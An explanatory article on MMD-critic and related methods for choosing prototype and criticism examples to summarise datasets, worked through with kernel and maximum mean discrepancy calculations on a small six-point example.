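# Prototypes and criticisms: explaining datasets and models with representative and poorly represented examples

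## Explaining with examples, and how to measure whether a few points represent many

Prototypes and criticisms are real data points that help explain a dataset or a machine-learning model trained on it. An algorithm picks a set of prototypes to represent the dataset. Criticisms are points where those prototypes give a wrong impression of how dense the data are, for instance because the dataset holds many similar points and none of them is a prototype. The best-known method for finding both is MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016).

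Suppose someone has a million images, or a classifier trained on them, and time to look at only fifty. Fifty random images would be a fair sample, but they would probably miss anything rare. If a thousand of the million show some unusual kind of scene, there is a 95% chance that none of the fifty will. Taking the fifty most typical images can be worse, because they may all be typical in the same way. The person therefore needs a rule for picking the fifty, based on a measure of how well a small set represents a large one.

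Typical images alone can also lead people to over-generalize. In the slides for their talk, Kim and colleagues cite cognitive science research on how people, including firefighters, reason from examples and on how readily people over-generalize. Criticisms are meant to counter this tendency. Gao (2026), in *A Witness for Interpretability*, compares using prototypes and criticisms together to good software testing, where a programmer tries a few ordinary inputs and then the edge cases.

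### What different examples explain

An example-based explanation, one of several common forms of explanation, consists of data points shown to a person. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists it alongside feature scores, which rate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction, and surrogate models, which imitate a complicated model with a simple one. Example-based explanations are also called "instance-based", "case-based" and "record-based" (*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

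Which points to show depends on what the person wants to know.

| Example | What a person learns from it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | What is typical of the data | Pick a small set that resembles the whole dataset |
| Criticism | What the typical examples miss | Look for points where the prototypes misstate the density |
| Nearest neighbour | What resembles this case | Take the training points closest to the case |
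| Influential training point | What changed this prediction | Estimate how the prediction would move without the point |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed this prediction | Take the closest point for which the model predicts something else |

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant. The nearest neighbours are the past applicants most like this one. The counterfactual is the most similar applicant whom the model would accept. An influential training point is a past record whose removal would noticeably change the applicant's score, even if it doesn't resemble the applicant much. Prototypes and criticisms, by contrast, describe the bank's applicants as a whole, so they are the same whichever applicant's decision is being explained.

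Some of the examples in the table are hard to obtain. Measuring influence exactly requires retraining the model without each training point in turn, so practitioners estimate it from the trained model's gradients. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites evidence that these estimates are fragile for deep networks. A sparse dataset may not contain a close counterfactual, so many counterfactual methods generate an artificial data point. Poché and colleagues prefer "natural" examples, which are taken directly from the training data. They argue that a real example is plausible by definition, while a generated one needs a second model to explain the first and may not resemble any real data.

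In the bank's case, the prototypes are real customers, so anyone who reads the explanation also reads their records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* counts this as a privacy breach that example-based methods can cause. People outside the majority group may also learn little from the prototypes if nearly all of them come from that group, a concern that *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises.

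Most prototype methods choose their points without using a model, as Poché and colleagues note, so the points describe the data. The fairness survey describes prototypes and criticisms as a way to explain a model's behavior, but they do this only when someone runs the model on the chosen points and inspects its predictions, or when the similarity measure comes from the model.

The word "prototype" also refers to a learned image patch in part-prototype image networks, of which ProtoPNet is the standard example. The network stores its prototypes as weights, adjusts them during training and ties each one to a patch of a training image. To classify a new image, it compares the image's patches with the prototypes and adds up the similarities, weighted by how strongly each prototype counts for each class. An MMD-critic prototype is a whole photograph rather than a patch such as one bird's beak,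 and no classifier has to depend on it.

### Clustering and model criticism

Prototype selection grew out of clustering, the division of a dataset into groups of similar points. The k-means algorithm describes each group by its average, which may not be a real data point. The average of a hundred faces, for example, is a blur. The k-medoids algorithm, from the 1980s, uses a real data point as the centre of each group. It picks the centres to minimise the total distance from every point to its nearest centre, and these centres can serve directly as prototypes. Later methods used class labels. ProtoSelect, which Bien and Tibshirani published in 2011, places a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and looks for a small number of candidates whose balls cover most points of their own class and few points of any other. It allows some points to remain uncovered, but does not pick out the most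 informative of them for a person to look at.

That further step and the word "criticism" both come from statistics. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), the statistician George Box argued that scientific learning alternates between estimation and criticism. Estimation takes a model for granted and works out its unknown quantities from the data, while criticism questions the model itself. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (1980), Bailey and Box asked whether the data and the current model roughly agree, and they gave the investigator two roles, "model sponsor" and "model critic". In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box wrote criticism as a subtraction, the model minus the new facts, which leaves the part of the data that the model fails to account for.

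In one of Box's examples, an investigator is about to run ten trials and expects a success rate of around 20%, with a stated degree of uncertainty. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible number of successes before any data arrive. Three successes have a probability of about 0.17 and would not be surprising, while eight have a probability of about 0.001. An investigator who saw eight could still combine the prior belief with the data to calculate a revised success rate, but that rate would not show that the model was a bad one. This is why Box insists that criticism is a separate job.

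Lloyd and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, took the term from Box and automated part of the work. Traditional checks require the analyst to decide beforehand which feature of the data to test, and choosing well takes expertise. Lloyd and Ghahramani instead used a general-purpose measure of the difference between two distributions to find where a fitted model most misrepresents its data. MMD-critic applies this idea to examples. A handful of prototypes replaces the fitted model, and the criticisms show where those prototypes represent the data poorly.

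### Kernels, bandwidth and embeddings

Any such comparison needs a way to score how alike two data points are. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that does this. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number σ is the bandwidth. It sets the distance over which two points still count as similar: at a distance of one bandwidth the score is 0.607, at two it is 0.135, and from four onwards it is practically nothing.

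For data with many variables, the squared distance between the two points replaces (x − y)². This works poorly for images, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes many pixel values even though a person sees the same picture. The common remedy is to compare embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a trained network uses to represent inputs internally, often the values in its last hidden layer. Two photographs then count as similar if their embeddings are close. Kim and colleagues used embeddings from an existing image network when they applied MMD-critic to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

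The following example dataset is small enough to check by hand. It has six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12, which form a group of three, a pair and an isolated point. The kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, so k = exp(−(x − y)²/2). For each point, the table gives its average similarity to all six points, including itself.

| Point | Similarities that are not close to 0 | Mean similarity to the data |
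|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (itself), 0.607, 0.135 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 1 (itself), 0.607, 0.607 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 1 (itself), 0.607, 0.135 | 0.290 |
| 6 | 1 (itself), 0.607 | 0.268 |
| 7 | 1 (itself), 0.607 | 0.268 |
| 12 | 1 (itself) | 0.167 |

The last column measures density. It is highest at 1, which has a close neighbour on either side, and lowest at 12, where the whole score of one sixth comes from the point's similarity to itself. The column's average is 0.275.

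### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions or two sets of points. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) developed it to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Biologists face this problem when two laboratories have measured the same kind of tissue and want to know whether they can pool the results.

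The idea is to take some function, average it over each sample and see how far apart the two averages are. A single function can easily miss a difference. The function f(x) = x compares only the means, and two very different samples can have the same mean. MMD is therefore the largest gap that any function in a whole family can produce:

MMD = the maximum, over functions f in the family, of (average of f over the data − average of f over the other sample).

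The family of functions must be rich enough to detect any real difference, but it can't be unlimited. If every continuous function were allowed, some function would separate almost any two finite samples, even two from the same source, and the measure would be useless. Gretton and colleagues build the family from the kernel. For a fixed point x, k(x, ·) is a smooth bump centred on x. The family consists of weighted sums of such bumps, and limits of those sums, with a cap on their overall size. The function that achieves the maximum is called the witness function, and it shows where the two samples differ.

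With this family nobody has to search for the maximum. MMD turns out to be the distance between two averages, the average bump of the data and the average bump of the other sample. Gretton and colleagues call such an average a "mean embedding", which has nothing to do with the embeddings inside a neural network. The square of a distance between a and b expands as a·a − 2a·b + b·b, and the product of two bumps in this space of functions is just the kernel score of their centres. For m data points x and n chosen points p, that gives

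MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, pⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. In words, it is the mean similarity within the data, minus twice the mean similarity between the data and the chosen points, plus the mean similarity within the chosen points.

The first term depends only on the data, so it stays the same whichever points we choose. For the six points, it is 0.275. The middle term rewards chosen points that lie where the data are dense. The last term penalizes redundancy, since it grows when the chosen points resemble one another.

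Two properties make this a sensible measure. MMD² cannot be negative, because a valid kernel must be positive definite. And Gretton and colleagues report that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Other kernels can miss some differences. One that multiplies the two numbers, k(x, y) = xy, compares only means. It puts the set {1, 6, 7} at distance zero from the six points, since both average 4.67, even though the set has nothing near 12. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances, but it still misses differences in the shape of the tails.

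The sums above include each point's similarity to itself, which affects the numbers. Gretton and colleagues also give a version that leaves these self-similarities out, which is an unbiased estimate when the two samples are independent. That version can go below zero, though, and for a single chosen point it would require dividing by zero, so the six-point figures include the self-similarities. Prototypes are not an independent sample in any case, because an algorithm picks them from the data to make MMD small. The distance is still meaningful, but the significance test that Gretton and colleagues built on it does not apply.

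It does apply to a fitted model, which is how Lloyd and Ghahramani used it. In one example, they fitted a normal distribution to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, drew 1,000 artificial measurements from it and compared the two sets. The test rejected the model with a p-value below 0.001, and the witness function showed that the fitted curve had too little mass in the centre and too much on either side.

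For the six points, here is what the formula gives for three possible choices.

| Chosen points | Twice the mean similarity to the data | Mean similarity within the chosen points | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.659 | 0.803 | 0.419 |
| 0 and 7 | 0.558 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| 1, 6 and 7 | 0.603 | 0.468 | 0.140 |

Individually, 0 and 1 are more typical of the data than 0 and 7, as the second column shows. But 0 and 1 are near-duplicates, and the penalty for this outweighs the gain. The pair 0 and 7 covers two groups and is closer to the data overall, with an MMD² about half as large. MMD-critic searches for a set of prototypes that makes MMD², the last column, small. The points 1, 6 and 7 have a lower MMD² than either pair, at 0.140, but none of them is near 12.

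## What makes a data point a prototype

MMD scores a set of points as a whole, so in MMD-critic a data point is a prototype only as a member of a set. Earlier methods use other definitions. In k-medoids, a prototype is the centre of a cluster. In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011), it is a point whose neighbourhood contains many points of its own class and few of any other. The three definitions often select similar points on tidy data, but they treat isolated points, overlapping classes and crowded groups differently.

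### The centre of a cluster

In k-medoids, the user sets a number m, and the algorithm picks m data points, called medoids, as centres. It tries to minimize the total distance from the data points to their nearest medoids. A common search starts from some set of medoids and keeps swapping one for another data point as long as the total falls. The method needs only the distances between pairs of points, not averages, so it also works on data such as protein sequences.

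For the six points at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12, k-medoids with m = 2 chooses 1 and 7, for a total distance of 8. Replacing 7 with 6 would raise the total to 9, because the isolated point at 12 must belong to some cluster and is closer to 7. Distance keeps growing, so even a faraway point affects which point is chosen as its cluster's centre. A Gaussian kernel gives 12 practically no similarity to either 6 or 7, so under MMD it has almost no influence on the choice between them.

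A medoid need not lie where the data are dense either. With m = 1, the points 2 and 6 tie for the smallest total distance, 22, because they are the two middle points on the line. The point 1, where the data are densest, has a total of 24.

If the data have class labels, the usual approach is to run k-medoids on each class separately. Bien and Tibshirani found two drawbacks. The user has to decide how many prototypes each class gets, and the algorithm ignores the other classes, so it does badly where classes overlap.

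### A ball around many points of one class

In ProtoSelect, a prototype covers the points within a fixed radius ε of it. The method aims to cover a whole class, avoid the other classes and use few prototypes. These aims conflict, so Bien and Tibshirani assign a penalty to each failure and minimise the total. This makes the task an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

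The main unknowns are yes-or-no choices. For each point xⱼ and each class l, αⱼₗ is 1 if xⱼ is a prototype for class l and 0 if it isn't. The programme is to minimise

Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ Σⱼₗ αⱼₗ

subject to two constraints for every data point xᵢ:

- the number of prototypes of its own class within ε of xᵢ is at least 1 − ξᵢ;
- the number of prototypes of other classes within ε of xᵢ is at most ηᵢ.

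The nonnegative variables ξᵢ and ηᵢ record failures. If no prototype of its own class covers xᵢ, ξᵢ has to be 1. If two prototypes of the wrong class cover it, ηᵢ has to be 2. The sum is therefore the number of uncovered points, plus the number of wrong coverings, plus λ times the number of prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of data points. This is so small that the number of prototypes matters only when choosing between sets with the same total number of failures.

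Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 belong to class A and 6, 7 and 12 to class B, with ε = 1.5 and λ = 1/6. A ball around 1 covers all of class A, and a ball around either 6 or 7 covers both. The point 12 also becomes a prototype, because leaving it uncovered would add 1 to the objective and a prototype adds only 1/6. The three prototypes bring the objective to 0.5.

If the label of 2 changes to B, a ball around 1 still covers 0 and 1, but it also wrongly covers 2. A ball around 0 covers only 0 and 1, so the prototype of class A moves from 1 to 0, even though 1 is the densest point in the dataset. The point 2 gets no prototype, because a ball around it would cover one point correctly and one wrongly, which gains nothing and adds a penalty of 1/6. Using labels this way keeps prototypes away from places where the classes mix.

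Solving such a programme exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the prototype with the largest net gain. This gain is the number of points of its own class that it newly covers, minus the number of points of other classes in its ball, minus λ. The algorithm stops when no candidate has a positive gain.

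The number of prototypes per class depends on how much the class varies. Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 7,291 images of handwritten digits collected from envelopes by the US Postal Service. They used a measure of distance that ignores small differences such as the thickness of the pen stroke. In their most accurate solution, the method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros as prototypes but only 7 of the 1,005 ones. People write ones in much the same way, and the first prototype, a one, covered 986 of the ones.

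### A member of a set that matches the data

MMD-critic uses neither clusters nor balls. It looks for the set S that maximises

J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) Σ k(xⱼ, xₗ),

where |S| is the number of prototypes, i runs over the data, and j and l run over the prototypes. These are the last two terms of MMD² with their signs reversed. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper under the title *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, labels them "relevancy" and "redundancy".

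Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising MMD². For the six points, J = 0.275 − MMD². For the empty set, J is 0 by definition.

MMD compares densities, so it favors prototypes that are split among groups in the same proportions as the data. In a dataset of 90 nearly identical photographs of a beach and 10 nearly identical photographs of a forest, with no similarity between the two scenes, 10 prototypes match the data best if 9 show the beach and 1 shows the forest. Bien and Tibshirani's method, with the scenes as classes, would stop after choosing one photograph of each.

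With only two prototypes, MMD-critic would show the beach twice and leave out the forest. If a fraction p of the data and a fraction q of the prototypes show the beach, MMD² is 2(p − q)². Here p is 0.9, so one photograph of each scene gives 2 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.32, while two photographs of the beach give 2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02. Two beach photographs match the density of the data more closely, but a viewer would learn more if the second one showed the forest. The problem arises because every prototype counts equally, and methods that weight prototypes avoid it.

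### Choosing the points one at a time

There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 points out of 1,000, so MMD-critic can't try them all. Instead, it uses greedy selection, starting with no prototypes and adding the point that gives the highest J at each step. Choosing the 50 prototypes this way takes fewer than 50,000 evaluations of J.

The table shows the first three steps for the six points, again with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Each entry is the MMD² that would result from adding that candidate, so each step adds the candidate with the lowest entry in its column.

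| Candidate | First pick | Second pick, after 1 | Third pick, after 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0.419 | 0.125 |
| 1 | **0.538** | – | – |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.419 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.740 | **0.139** | – |
| 7 | 0.740 | 0.139 | 0.140 |
| 12 | 0.942 | 0.240 | **0.073** |

The first prototype is the point at 1. With a single prototype the redundancy term is always 1, so only density matters, and this point is the densest. At the second step, the points at 0 and 2 are still denser than those at 6 and 7, but the redundancy term penalizes them for their similarity to the prototype at 1. The second prototype is 6, which narrowly beats 7 with an MMD² of 0.13864 against 0.13869. The two would tie without the other groups, but 6 is slightly closer to the point at 2. The choice of 6 over 7 is therefore not meaningful.

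If the user asks for a third prototype, the algorithm picks 12. An isolated point is a bad first prototype, but it becomes a good one once the denser groups have prototypes. Adding 7 instead would make the set worse, raising MMD² from 0.139 to 0.140, because the pair at 6 and 7 would then have two of the three prototypes but only two of the six data points.

### Does the usual guarantee apply?

A greedy algorithm never revisits its earlier choices, so it can end up with a poor set. For some objectives, however, a well-known theorem limits the damage. The objective must have three properties:

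- It is normalized, which means that the empty set scores 0.
- It is monotone, so that adding a point never lowers the score.
- It is submodular, so that a given point adds less, or at most the same, when more points are already in the set.

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, write submodularity as an inequality. If S is contained in a larger set T and the point i is in neither, then

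J(S with i) − J(S) ≥ J(T with i) − J(T).

In the same way, a security camera in a building's lobby adds less to the area watched if other cameras already see part of the lobby.

When all three properties hold, m greedy steps achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any m points can reach. This follows because adding all m points of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. By submodularity, one of those points must close at least 1/m of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original, which is always less than 1/e. Ji Gao (2017), in a talk also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, adds that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for every such objective unless P = NP.

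Kim and colleagues present J as submodular if the kernel matrix, the table of all pairwise similarities, is "diagonally dominant". This means that each point's similarity to itself exceeds its similarities to all the other points added together. The full theorem asks for more. Szabó (2017), in a third talk titled *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, sets out its conditions and the derivation. No similarity may be negative, every point must have the same similarity to itself, k*, and the matrix must be diagonally dominant. In addition, the similarity between any two different points must be no more than

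k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

Jitkrittum and Ji Gao give the same limit. For six points the denominator is 273, so no two points may have a similarity above 0.0037, but neighbours in the six-point dataset have a similarity of 0.607. For 1,000 points the limit is about one billionth. With a Gaussian kernel, this means that no two points may lie within 6.4 bandwidths of each other.

Szabó and Jitkrittum both note that a narrow enough Gaussian kernel meets the condition for any fixed set of distinct points, and Jitkrittum asks what happens when n is very large. But such a kernel no longer measures resemblance, because every point is similar only to itself.

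In that extreme case J is easy to calculate directly from its definition. Each prototype has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to everything else, so its mean similarity to the data is 1/n. The redundancy term for m prototypes is m/m², or 1/m. This gives

J = 2/n − 1/m.

The formula depends on how many prototypes there are but not on which points they are, so any 50 points would score exactly the same as any other 50. The choice of points also hardly matters under the theorem's condition, which allows only tiny similarities above zero. For 1,000 points, the scores of any two sets of equal size then differ by less than three billionths.

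By this formula, J is negative until m reaches n/2, but the empty set has J = 0. Adding the first prototype lowers the score from 0 to 2/n − 1, which is −0.667 for six points and −0.998 for 1,000, so J is not monotone. Adding the second prototype then raises the score by 1/2. J is therefore not submodular either, because under submodularity no later gain could exceed the first. Szabó's derivation contains the same expression, 2/n − 1/m, which is undefined at m = 0, so the empty set needs separate treatment. The theorem as stated fails when the empty set is included.

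In the extreme case, the gains after the first prototype are always positive and always shrinking. Going from m prototypes to m + 1 adds 1/m − 1/(m + 1), so the successive gains are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. A weaker guarantee therefore holds if the data meet the similarity limit. After the first pick, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best further improvement available to sets that contain that pick, but the first pick itself may be a poor one.

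Ordinary data don't meet the limit, and the properties can then fail later too, as the six points show. Adding 7 to the prototypes 1 and 6 lowers J, so J is not monotone. If the algorithm continues until it has chosen all six points, its gains after the first pick are 0.399, 0.066, 0.019, 0.027 and 0.028. The last two gains are larger than the third, which couldn't happen if J were submodular.

Kim and colleagues left weaker conditions on the kernel matrix to future work. Gurumoorthy and colleagues addressed this by adding weights to the prototypes. Their version works with any symmetric positive definite kernel and has its own guarantee, based on a looser form of submodularity.

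### Why greedy selection can still work

The 63% guarantee ensures a good result, but greedy selection can also do well without it. On a small dataset, we can try every set of prototypes and compare the best one with the greedy choice, a check that Vidal and Ferry recommend for heuristics in general. The last column gives the average result of drawing the prototypes at random, with repeats allowed.

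| Number of prototypes | Greedy choice | MMD² of greedy choice | Lowest possible MMD² | Average MMD² of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1, 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 12 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 6, 12 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

Greedy selection finds a best set of one, two or three prototypes. For four, the best set is 0, 2, 7 and 12, which greedy selection can't reach because it has already chosen 1 and 6. The greedy set of four still has a J of 0.221, 92% of the best value, 0.241.

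The comparison with random draws points to a more general reason for the method's success. Adding a random data point as the next prototype would, on average, move the set towards the data, because the set should match the average of the data. The best candidate must do at least as well as a random one does on average. So if the algorithm may choose the same point more than once, greedy selection never does worse than the average of random draws in the last column, and it usually does much better.

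Pronzato (2021), in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, proves a bound that doesn't rely on submodularity or on dissimilar points. After m greedy steps, MMD² is at most a constant times (1 + log m)/m above the lowest value that any non-negative weighting of the candidates could reach. With a Gaussian kernel the constant is 2, so the excess is at most about 0.2 after 50 steps and 0.016 after 1,000. Pronzato's experiments suggest that such bounds are too pessimistic. The bound limits how far the chosen points are from the data, whereas the 63% guarantee compares them with the best set of the same size.

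Teymur, Gorham and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Quantisation of Probability Measures Using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, analyse a similar algorithm and try to make it less short-sighted. Their variant solves an integer programme to choose several points together at each step or, in the extreme case, all the points at once. They report that standard solvers can solve the programme exactly for moderate numbers of candidates. Their versions may choose the same point more than once. Requiring distinct points, as MMD-critic does, makes choosing them all at once NP-hard.

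### Testing prototypes by classifying digits

Kim and colleagues tested their prototypes by using them in a nearest-prototype classifier, which gives a new point the label of the most similar prototype. If every training point is a prototype, this is the nearest-neighbour classifier. With fewer prototypes, the error rate gives some idea of how much information about the classes has been lost.

They used the postal digits, which come with 2,007 further images for testing, and compared the images pixel by pixel with a Gaussian kernel. They tried a "global" version of the kernel, which ignores the labels, and a "local" version, which sets the similarity of two images to 0 if they show different digits. With the local kernel, a seven can never be redundant with a one, however alike they look. The baselines were k-medoids and the method of Bien and Tibshirani.

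Jitkrittum reproduces the resulting plot of test error for up to 4,000 prototypes. Kim and colleagues report that MMD-critic performed comparably to the baselines or better, and that the global kernel did slightly better than the local one. They found MMD-critic "particularly effective at selecting the first few prototypes", since its error fell fastest at the start. Szabó says the advantage holds up to about 1,000 prototypes, as does a referee in the reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that the NIPS conference published (2016).

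An early advantage is useful in a summary, which has to be short. But 1,000 prototypes are about a seventh of the training images, far more than anyone would look through for an explanation. So the test is more informative about compressing a dataset than about choosing ten or twenty examples for a person.

Another referee asked whether the local kernel requires the labels of the test images, which would give away the answers. It would, and the classifier would then always be right, because a test image would be similar only to prototypes of its own digit. The published paper says so in a footnote and explains that the classifier compared test images using the global kernel, whichever kernel had selected the prototypes. A third referee in the NIPS reviews thought that the prototype half of the method was not qualitatively different from many earlier distance-based methods. The digit results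 are consistent with that view, because a new definition of a prototype led to similar accuracy.

Accuracy only indirectly measures whether prototypes explain anything. Bien and Tibshirani call classification error "a convenient metric" for showing that their method is reasonable, and say that building a classifier is not their focus. An earlier version, *Classification by Set Cover* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2009), presented the same programme as a new classifier, the "prototype vector machine".

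A set of prototypes can classify well without being typical of the data. Take the six points with 0, 1 and 2 in class A and the others in class B. The prototypes 1 and 6 classify all six correctly. So do 2 and 6, the two points on either side of the border between the classes, but they represent the data less well, with an MMD² of 0.217 instead of 0.139. Bien and Tibshirani observe that methods designed to shrink a training set for a classifier tend to keep such border points, while their own method keeps points from the regions where one class dominates. Border points matter most for accurate classification, but a person who saw only those would get a misleading idea of what a typical member of each class looks like.

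Artificial prototypes, such as averages, may classify better than real images because an algorithm can place them anywhere, but Bien and Tibshirani think this freedom makes them harder to interpret. In their comparison, averages of many handwritten digits were blurrier and less varied than prototypes that were single images.

The test also can't show whether MMD-critic's criticisms are useful, because, as Kim and colleagues note in their slides, it evaluates only the prototypes. It doesn't involve people either. Someone looking at the prototypes doesn't compare pixels, and may notice a crossed seven or a slanted four that has no effect on the error rate.

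Bien and Tibshirani's results show how far the two aims can diverge. Their lowest test error on the digits was 2.49%, compared with 3.09% for a nearest-neighbour classifier that used every training image. Reaching 2.49% took 3,372 prototypes, nearly half of the training set, and each of the last 2,914 that the greedy algorithm chose covered only itself.

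## What makes a data point a criticism

If the prototypes are 1 and 6, neither resembles the point at 12, so someone who saw only the prototypes would have no reason to suspect that it exists. MMD-critic finds such points by comparing the density of the data at each data point with the density estimated from the prototypes alone.

### The argument for showing criticisms

The case that Kim and colleagues make for criticisms has four steps:

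1. People make sense of a complicated dataset through examples.
2. Prototypes show what is common in the dataset.
3. People over-generalize, so they tend to assume that what they have seen holds for the rest.
4. People therefore also need to see what the prototypes miss.

Kim and colleagues say in their paper's abstract that prototypes alone are "rarely sufficient" for a complex distribution. They conclude in their slides that the full picture takes "majorities + minorities".

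Much depends on the third step. The slides support it with work by Zebrowitz (2010) and Schaller (2006) that connects over-generalizing with evolutionary theory. That evidence is about people in general, and someone who knows the subject may over-generalize less. For example, a dog breeder who sees five ordinary photographs of spaniels already knows that some owners dress their dogs up.

Showing more prototypes would be simpler than adding criticisms, but it can make an unusual point look typical. In the six-point dataset, greedy selection picks 12 as the third prototype. If the user stops at two, MMD-critic picks 12 as the first criticism instead. Three prototypes of equal standing suggest that about a third of the data resemble 12, when only one point in six does. Calling 12 a criticism presents it as an exception, but only if the viewer knows which examples are prototypes and which are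 criticisms.

In a dataset of spaniels, a criticism is a spaniel that looks unlike the prototypes, so it shows how much spaniels vary. One of the NIPS referees described criticisms as "negative examples" and pointed to psychological research on how people learn a category from examples and non-examples. The comparison is only partly apt, because a non-example comes from outside the category. It might be a cat, which helps a learner see where the category of spaniels ends.

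### Deriving the witness function

The witness function is the function whose averages over the data and over the prototypes differ most, and finding it takes one step of geometry. In the space of functions where MMD is a distance, averaging f over a set of points gives the same number as multiplying f by the set's average bump. The gap for f is therefore

f · (average bump of the data − average bump of the prototypes).

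The product of two arrows of fixed length is largest when they point in the same direction. The best f therefore points in the direction of the difference in brackets, and apart from its scale it is that difference. Its value at a point x is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σ k(x, pⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the n data points and the second over the prototypes in S. In words, it is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. In Szabó's derivation, the exact maximizer is this difference divided by MMD. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the order of the points, so MMD-critic leaves it out.

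Here are the values for the six points with prototypes 1 and 6, calculated before rounding.

| Point | Mean similarity to the data | Mean similarity to the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.303 | −0.013 |
| 1 (prototype) | 0.369 | 0.500 | −0.131 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.303 | −0.013 |
| 6 (prototype) | 0.268 | 0.500 | −0.232 |
| 7 | 0.268 | 0.303 | −0.036 |
| 12 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

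The point at 12 scores 0.167. The next candidate is the point at 7, whose value of −0.036 is about a fifth as large in magnitude. The prototype at 6 has the largest magnitude, with a value of −0.232, and would be a criticism if MMD-critic did not exclude prototypes.

The witness function also breaks MMD down by location. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) describes the MMD statistic as the difference between the witness function's averages over the two samples. In the table, the average is −0.043 over all six points and −0.182 over the two prototypes. The difference is 0.139, which equals the MMD² of the pair 1 and 6 when greedy selection chose it.

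The witness function measures how far two distributions deviate at each place, but its values are not exact differences in density, as *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) points out. The kernel blurs both distributions. Position 11 has no data and no prototypes, but the witness function is 0.101 there because 12 is one bandwidth away. A wider kernel would spread the influence of 12 further.

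### Too few prototypes nearby, or too many

A positive value means that the data are denser around a point than the prototypes are, as at 12. A negative value means that the prototypes overrepresent the area. The value at 7 is negative because its neighbour 6 makes up half of the prototypes, while 6 and 7 together make up only a third of the data.

Positive and negative values of f(x) both indicate errors about density, so MMD-critic ranks points by |f(x)|. This matches the slides by Kim and colleagues, which describe criticisms as representing the places where the two distributions differ most. It matches their argument less well, because people who over-generalize need to see what the prototypes miss, and only positive values indicate that.

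The two can conflict badly when there are few prototypes. If 1 is the only prototype, the witness function is −0.316 at 0 and 2, 0.268 at 6 and 7, and 0.167 at 12. MMD-critic then selects 0 and 2, the prototype's neighbours, as its first two criticisms, although half the data lie elsewhere.

Using more prototypes reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the data fall into groups of nearly identical points, and points from different groups have no similarity, the witness function at a point is its group's share of the data minus its group's share of the prototypes. For example, when a user asks for ten prototypes from 1,000 photographs of four kinds of scene, greedy selection chooses nine beaches and one forest, leaving the other two kinds without a prototype.

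| Scene | Photographs | Share of the data | Share of the prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Forest | 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| City | 30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Desert | 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first criticism is a second forest, almost identical to the one among the prototypes. MMD-critic doesn't allow a prototype to become a criticism, but it does allow near-duplicates of prototypes. The cities and deserts, which no prototype shows, come later. Someone looking at the second forest also can't tell whether forests are more common or less common than the prototypes suggest. Displaying the sign beside each criticism would make this clear.

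*Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a rule without the absolute value. A coreset is a small set of points that stands in for a large dataset, and its criticisms are the data points where the witness function is highest. Under this rule, the first criticism of the ten photographs would be a city. For the six points, with 1 as the only prototype, the first criticism would be 6.

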